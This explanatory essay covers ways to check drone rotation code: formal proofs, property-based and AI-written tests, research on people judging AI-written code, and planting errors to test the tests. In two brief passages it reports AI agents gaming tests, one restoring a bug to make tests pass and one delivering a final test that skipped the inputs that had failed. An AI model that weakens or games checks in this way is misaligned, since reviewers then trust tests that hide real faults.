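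AutoCert's hand-written patterns contain conventions of their own. The pattern for one rotation about the vertical axis lists the matrix's nine numbers column by column. Reading them row by row gives the transpose. If the person who wrote the pattern had confused the two orders, AutoCert could have searched for the wrong matrix and approved it.

### When the statement is wrong

The Saturn program shows how a logical derivation can produce wrong code. Amphion, a NASA system, derived the program from axioms, which are statements about geometry that it assumes are true. A faulty axiom made Amphion insert an unnecessary transpose, so its programs mixed up their frames. Lowry and colleagues discovered this only because they had developed their checker's axioms separately and in a different form. If they had reused Amphion's axioms, the checker might well have accepted the extra transpose.

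Several of AutoCert's axioms were also wrong at first, and random tests against a simple working model of the geometry found counterexamples to them. A false axiom is more dangerous than an ordinary bug because it can make provers accept wrong code. Random testing is therefore useful even alongside proofs, and it takes little extra work when the axioms are about matrices that a program can multiply.

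Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose a theorem about the drone assumes that the quaternion has unit length and that q₀ = 2. No such quaternion exists, since 2² is greater than 1, so any conclusion follows from these assumptions. Lean would accept the proof without a warning. AutoCert helps a little by listing assumptions that no proof used, which in one example were the latitude and longitude of the launch pad. Denney and Fischer left detecting contradictions for later work. A reviewer can guard against contradictions by asking for one concrete input that satisfies every assumption.

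Basir, Denney and Fischer, in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, argue that a proof is inadequate evidence by itself. They propose a file that accompanies the proofs and records the human judgements behind them. It includes

- evidence that each formal requirement matches the written one
- test results for the axioms
- the reasons for assumptions, such as why five decimal places are enough for the Earth's turning rate
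- a list of which variable in the code corresponds to which signal in the engineers' diagram, with a note that a reviewer has inspected it.

AutoCert can't infer the last item. If someone pairs a requirement with the wrong variable, the proof may be valid but concern the wrong quantity. The drone's convention sheet could be the start of such a file, with each formal definition next to the row it implements.

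### From the proved formula to the running program

Cook's theorems are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while his Python code stores about 16 significant digits. One theorem is that 1 + r₁₁ − r₂₂ − r₃₃ equals 4q₁², so the sum can never be negative. But in a test that Cook constructed, rounding made a sum of this kind negative, and the program failed.

*Converting between quaternions and rotation matrices* cites a published remedy that uses two expressions for each of these sums, chosen so that at least one should be numerically safe. The two expressions are equal for real numbers, so no theorem about real numbers can show why one is better. A proof about the program's actual arithmetic would have to bound the rounding error at each step. For most drone software, testing difficult cases, such as level flight and half turns, is probably a better use of time than writing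 such a proof.

The formula in the program can also differ from the one proved in Lean. The drone runs Python, so somebody has to copy the formula across, which is how Cook's typo arose. Comparing the Python function with the proved formula on a few random quaternions catches most copying errors, because two different polynomials rarely agree at random points. AutoCert avoids the copying by analysing the generated code, but its proofs cover only frames and units, not rounding.

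Affeldt and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They say that sensor calibration, the computer program and the underlying mathematics must all be right for the robot to determine which way is up, and their proof covers only the mathematics. For the drone, no proof can establish that the camera points forward or that its second axis points down, so someone has to check by looking.

Whether a non-expert can read the statement depends on how it is written. Twelve of Cook's theorems are long sums of products, and even a mathematician would need time to see that they never refer to a direction of rotation. AutoCert translates its requirements into English, for example that a variable is a quaternion representing a transformation from one named frame to another. Denney and Fischer asked a non-expert who knew code reviews and the general field to check some requirements by hand, and the reviewer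 gave up after four hours. Using the generated report on a different part of the code, the reviewer found the overall task easier but still had trouble connecting the code to the concepts. This was only one person, and the two parts of the code may have differed in difficulty.

Even the English version is still ambiguous about "from" and "to". In AutoCert's axioms, a matrix from frame 1 to frame 2 takes data in frame 1 and returns it in frame 2, but the sentence in the report could equally describe how the axes move. The physical case in the drone's theorem doesn't have this problem, because a reviewer can face east, turn left and see which way they are facing.

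## Using AI-written checks without expert knowledge

A reviewer who can't write a property-based test or a proof can ask an AI system for one, and will often ask the system that wrote the code. If the code follows the wrong convention, the tests may follow it too, and the incorrect code will pass them.

### Tests with the same mistake as the code

Suppose a model writes the drone's heading matrix with the minus sign on the wrong sine, which gives Rᵀ instead of R. It then writes a test and works out the expected position from the same formula:

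```
def heading_matrix(h):
    c, s = np.cos(h), np.sin(h)
    return np.array([[c, s, 0], [-s, c, 0], [0, 0, 1]])

def test_obstacle_position():
    #  5*cos(30) - 1*sin(30) + 10 = 13.83
    # -5*sin(30) - 1*cos(30) +  4 =  0.63
    m = camera_to_map(heading=30, position=(10, 4, 3), point=(1, 2, 5))
    assert np.allclose(m, (13.83, 0.63, 1), atol=0.01)
```

The test passes, and its comments show the calculation, but the obstacle is actually 5.1 m away at (14.83, 5.63, 1). If somebody corrects the matrix, the test fails. An AI agent told to make every test pass may well put the mistake back.

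He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, call this a "cycle of self-deception". They point out that working out the right output for a test can be as hard for a model as writing the program. They prefer to test properties, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On 100 competition programming problems, one model wrote correct programs for 63% but verified solutions correctly 87% of the time. On the hard problems, the figures were 32.4% and 76.5%.

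The idea suits a sorting program, because you can check that the output is in order without knowing how the program sorts. It helps less with the drone, because code with a transposed heading matrix still preserves distances and satisfies most of the other properties described earlier.

He and colleagues also discard any property that contradicts the examples supplied with the problem, which raised the figure from 87% to 93%. The reviewer can use known answers to filter the drone tests in the same way. When the drone faces north, the known answer puts the obstacle at (11, 9, 1). Code that returns this position will fail the test above, so either the test or the known answer must be wrong. The reviewer can check the known answer by facing north.

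Asking a different company's model for the tests may not be enough, because models from different companies can miss the same error. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a researcher at the security firm asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same translation and missed that C leaves the result undefined when the number gets too large, while Python returns a larger number. The error is minor, because the two versions agree wherever C defines a result.

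If two models each transpose the heading matrix one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will transpose it one time in a hundred. If they learned the mistake from the same textbooks, both could transpose it as often as one time in ten. Someone who only compares their answers can't tell which case applies.

### False alarms and missed bugs

A test can fail on correct code or pass on wrong code. The first error wastes the reviewer's time, and the second is more dangerous.

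In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) measured how often an AI agent's bug reports were false alarms. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, reads a Python module, proposes properties that the module should have according to its documentation or code, then writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault. It produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 popular packages. Two of the researchers graded 50 reports drawn from the 80% that the model rated highest. They judged 56% valid and 32% worth sending to the developers. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score from the model, 18 were valid.

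The grading was hard even for people who knew the subject. The two researchers' agreement score was only 0.31 before they discussed their differences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some alarms were false because the agent had misread what the developers intended. For example, one of its tests required a date library's Easter function always to return a Sunday. The function doesn't do so for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ. Each side was right under its own convention, which also happens often with rotations.

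In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. Its tests produced 627 distinct failures, but only nine of the 30 that the researchers sampled were real bugs. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, four of 30 were real bugs, but the samples are too small to show that the agent was better.

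The results were much better for the bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported to developers. An AI agent first discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of the 180 reports, developers have so far confirmed 109, including 65 new bugs, and rejected three. Only 24 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The others were wrong results, the kind of bug the drone's reviewer has to worry about.

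In a sample of 500 tests from the same study, the property being tested came from documentation in 78% of cases and from the code in 14%. A drone project without a convention sheet gives the model little documentation, so more of the properties will come from the code. A test based on the code tends to repeat the code's mistakes.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs AI-written tests miss. The researchers planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, including sign errors and swapped arguments, and made sure each library's own tests still passed. A model received the documentation and the faulty library. It got credit for a bug only if one of its tests failed with the bug present and passed once the researchers removed the bug. When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs.

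The prompt strongly affected how many bugs Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models, found. When asked only for a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39.3% of the bugs overall. It found about 81% when told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of every line of the convention sheet.

Jing and colleagues examined samples of the failures. With the open-ended prompt, 59% came from a wrong expected value, like the 13.83 above. With the property-based prompt, 31% came from tests that discarded exactly the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% from generators whose range didn't include them. In the drone's tests, for example, a line might skip every tilt above 80° because of trouble near the vertical, so the nose-down case would never run. Naziri and colleagues describe a similar case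 in which the agent found a failure, reported it, and delivered a final test that no longer generated the failing inputs. The reviewer should ask for the report as well as the tests, and for a list of any inputs the tests leave out.

### Tests that are valid but weak

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that weak properties give a "false sense of security". For example, a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order will pass even if the function ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on.

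The tool PROBE sets two AI agents against each other. One writes a property-based test, and the other tries to write an incorrect program that still passes it. If the second agent succeeds, the first has to strengthen the test. Its developers compared PROBE with other tools by planting 695 errors in 82 functions, and separately had three people judge 20 tests from each tool.

| Tool | Valid tests out of 20 | Planted errors caught |
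|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 with retrieved context | 14 | 73.1% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 70.8% |
| PROBE with Qwen3-80B | 19 | 78.0% |

All of Claude Code's sampled tests were valid, but it caught the fewest errors of the four tools, possibly because it chose cautious properties to test. The last column includes only functions for which every tool's test passed on the original code, so it excludes many of the invalid tests. Without the second agent, PROBE's score fell by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

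PROBE's one invalid test came from an ambiguous description. According to its documentation, a function in the mathematics library SymPy returns "<" if a < b, so the test required the function to rank x² below x³. But the function compares only broad classes of growth rate, and it treats all positive powers of x as equal.

A reviewer can copy PROBE's method with an ordinary chatbot. In a new conversation, the reviewer supplies the drone's tests and asks for a program that passes them all but puts the obstacle in the wrong place. If the tests check only distances, determinants and round trips, a program that ignores the drone's heading meets both conditions.

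Asking for examples as well as properties also helps. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty programs. Each kind caught 11 bugs, and together they caught 13. The researchers had first removed tests with wrong expected values, which a non-expert may not be able to do.

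### How well people judge AI-written code

Reading AI-written checks is an unreliable way to find the wrong ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with an AI-written condition that the output was supposed to satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both.

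In the worst example, a function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. The AI-written condition rejected the correct answer if the first list contained a duplicate. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it spotted the problem. Neither programming experience nor experience with such conditions predicted who did well. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than having no explanation did.

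Many programmers don't read AI-written code closely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, of whom 25% said they thoroughly read every line of it before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs, but all of this is self-reported.

The closest evidence on non-programmers comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), in which ten marketing and sales professionals looked for flaws in AI-written analyses of sales data. They saw a plain-language description of the method instead of the code. A note on every task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. Even so, participants found no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI had to find the best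 price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu split the descriptions into clear steps, and eight of nine people caught the price mistake. When the descriptions also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. The alternatives did seem to help on other tasks. People were also better at spotting something wrong than something missing, which is a problem for anyone reading a list of tests, because the most important fault may be a missing case.

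### Questions a reviewer can answer

People judge AI-written code better when they are shown concrete inputs and outputs. An early experiment by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave 15 programmers five AI-written solutions to a small problem and asked which, if any, was correct. When they saw only the code, they were right 40% of the time. When a tool first asked them to approve or reject two example results and then removed the solutions that disagreed with their answers, they were right 84% of the time. When they had to supply the results themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better statistically than 40%.

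One question, about the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6 when counting from 0, shows the difference between the last two versions. Everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might not have caught the error if the tool had suggested 3. The 84% is probably optimistic because the study was small, used a model from 2023 and used tests that were sure to eliminate a wrong solution.

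The tool asks about inputs on which its candidate programs disagree. If P candidates pass a suggested test and F fail it, the test's score is

score = min(P, F) / max(P, F).

Suppose a model writes five versions of the drone's code, three correct and two with a transposed rotation. When the drone is level and facing west, all five agree, so the score is 0 and the question isn't worth asking. When the drone is level and facing north, three versions put the obstacle one metre east and five metres north of the drone, and two put it one metre west and five metres south. The score is then 2/3, and anyone who can read a compass can answer the question. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends this approach because it focuses a person's effort on the places where the model may have misunderstood the request.

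But if all five versions transpose the rotation, every test scores 0 and the tool produces no questions. The reviewer's list therefore has to include the north-facing question from the start.

Showing intermediate values also helps. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), 17 people checked AI-written code, some with a display of each variable's value beside the line that computed it. All six failures to judge the code correctly were among people without the display. For the drone, the program can print the body coordinates in words, such as "forward 5, left −1, up −2". If it prints "left 1" for an obstacle on the right of the photo, the reviewer can spot the sign error without reading code.

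### Facts first, then a second program

The reviewer should write the convention sheet and at least the expected answers for the north-facing and nose-down cases before seeing any code or AI-written test, so that a plausible suggestion doesn't influence them. The AI may read these answers but must not change them, and the reviewer should check the code against them again after every repair.

In an example from Trail of Bits, a plagiarism detector crashed, and Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared and the explanation sounded right, but the program's output was now empty. The existing tests failed, which led the reviewer to the real cause, two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

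The way a reviewer describes a failed test affects how well a model repairs the code. On hard competition problems, He and colleagues found that a model's success rate after one repair rose from 28.1% to 32.0% when the feedback included the expected and actual outputs, and to 36.2% when it named the general rule the code had broken. Simple failing inputs worked better than complicated ones. So the reviewer might write, "When the level drone faces north, objects on its right must be to its east", and attach one simple failing example.

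The next step is a second program to compare with the first on random inputs. A library such as SciPy can serve, as described earlier. Otherwise a different model can write one from the convention sheet, without seeing the first program and preferably by a different method. For the drone, it could avoid matrices and quaternions and add up three arrows:

m = t + 5·(nose) − 1·(left) − 2·(up)

"Nose", "left" and "up" are the map directions in which the drone's nose, left side and top point. When the drone is level and faces north, they are (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so m = (10, 4, 3) + (0, 5, 0) + (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −2) = (11, 9, 1). The program can print the three directions, and a reviewer can check each one against a model aircraft or a hand.

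If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, and checking them against a known answer may show which. If they agree, they may still share a mistake, so the results of both must also match the known answers.

### Planting errors in the drone's code

Planting errors in the code shows whether the tests would catch a mistake. In a separate conversation, the reviewer asks an AI model to make several copies of the code with one error in each, then runs the tests on every copy. Free tools such as mutmut, which Li and colleagues used, make small changes automatically, but a model can also plant mistakes that are specific to geometry.

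Suppose the AI has written two tests for the drone. One compares the obstacle's position at a heading of 30° with an expected answer. The other is the random test from earlier, which checks that the conversion is a rotation plus a shift and not a mirror image. The next table covers seven errors added first to correct code and then to code that already has the transposed rotation. In the second case, the expected answer comes from the same wrong formula.

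| Planted error | In correct code | In transposed code |
|---|---|---|
| None | (14.83, 5.63, 1), passes | (13.83, 0.63, 1), passes |
| Rotation transposed (again) | (13.83, 0.63, 1), caught | (14.83, 5.63, 1), caught |
| Turns in the wrong order | no change, missed | no change, missed |
| Sign of "left" missed | (13.83, 7.37, 1), caught | (14.83, 2.37, 1), caught |
| Quaternion order wxyz read as xyzw | (15, 5.87, 4.23), caught | (15, 3.87, 5.23), caught |
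| Cook's typo in the matrix | no change, caught by the random test | no change, caught by the random test |
| Degrees used as radians | (9.78, −1.09, 1), caught | (11.76, 8.79, 1), caught |
| Drone's position not added | (4.83, 1.63, −2), caught | (3.83, −3.37, −2), caught |

The tests catch six of the seven errors in both columns. In the last column, one of those six changes actually fixes the code by transposing the matrix a second time. A high score therefore shows only that the tests detect changes to the code, which may have been wrong to begin with.

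The reviewer can tell the two cases apart by using their own answers in the tests. The transposed code fails the north-facing test before anyone plants an error. Planting the wrong order of turns in the correct code makes the nose-down test fail, so each of the seven planted errors now causes at least one test to fail.

Each row of the convention sheet provides at least one more error to plant. For example, the program could measure the heading clockwise, or a positive tilt angle could raise the nose instead of lowering it. The nose-down test catches the tilt error because the camera then looks straight up and the obstacle lands at (11, 6, 15) instead of (11, 2, 5).

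The tests so far miss the roll error, in which a positive angle lowers the drone's left side instead of its right. The drone doesn't roll in either of the reviewer's tests or in the AI's 30° test, and the random test accepts any rotation. Catching the error takes one more test with a known answer, in which the drone is at (10, 4, 10), facing north with its right side straight down. Five metres ahead is still north, but one metre to the right is now down, and two metres below the drone is now west, because its underside faces west. The obstacle is therefore at (8, 9, 9), but the code with the planted error puts it at (12, 9, 11).

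A surviving error may also be harmless, such as replacing q with −q. The reviewer can ask the AI to run the original and altered code on thousands of random inputs and show one that gives different positions. Such an input reveals a gap in the tests and roughly where it is. If the AI finds none, the change probably makes no difference, provided the inputs include level flight, half turns and a nose pointing straight up or down.

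The reviewer should read the test output rather than rely on the AI's summary of it. For each planted error, at least one test that passes on the original code must fail. Jing and colleagues use the same rule for scoring.

### When to ask an expert

Some code has no simple case for which a non-expert can work out the correct answer. For example, when a program estimates a drone's orientation from gyroscope readings, its output depends on the drone's whole history of motion and on the weight it gives each sensor. A reviewer can check that the estimate turns the right way, but would struggle to say how far it should drift in ten minutes. The same applies to programs that correct for lens distortion or fit a rotation to noisy measurements.

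When two programs match every known answer but differ elsewhere, an expert should also decide what the difference means. If they differ only when the nose points almost straight up or down, the cause may be rounding, two valid sets of angles for the same orientation, or a real bug. Agreement among additional models is poor evidence because they may share the same mistake.

An expert should also set the tolerance, because a loose one lets small errors through and one as tight as a billionth of a metre may reject correct code after a harmless change. The right tolerance depends on the camera, the position sensor and how close the drone flies to obstacles.

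Sometimes the user needs to ask someone other than a geometer. The Easter and SymPy alarms came from misunderstandings about what a function was for, and only someone who knew the developers' intention could settle them. If the maker of the drone's autopilot doesn't say which way positive roll turns, the user has to ask the manufacturer or test the real hardware.
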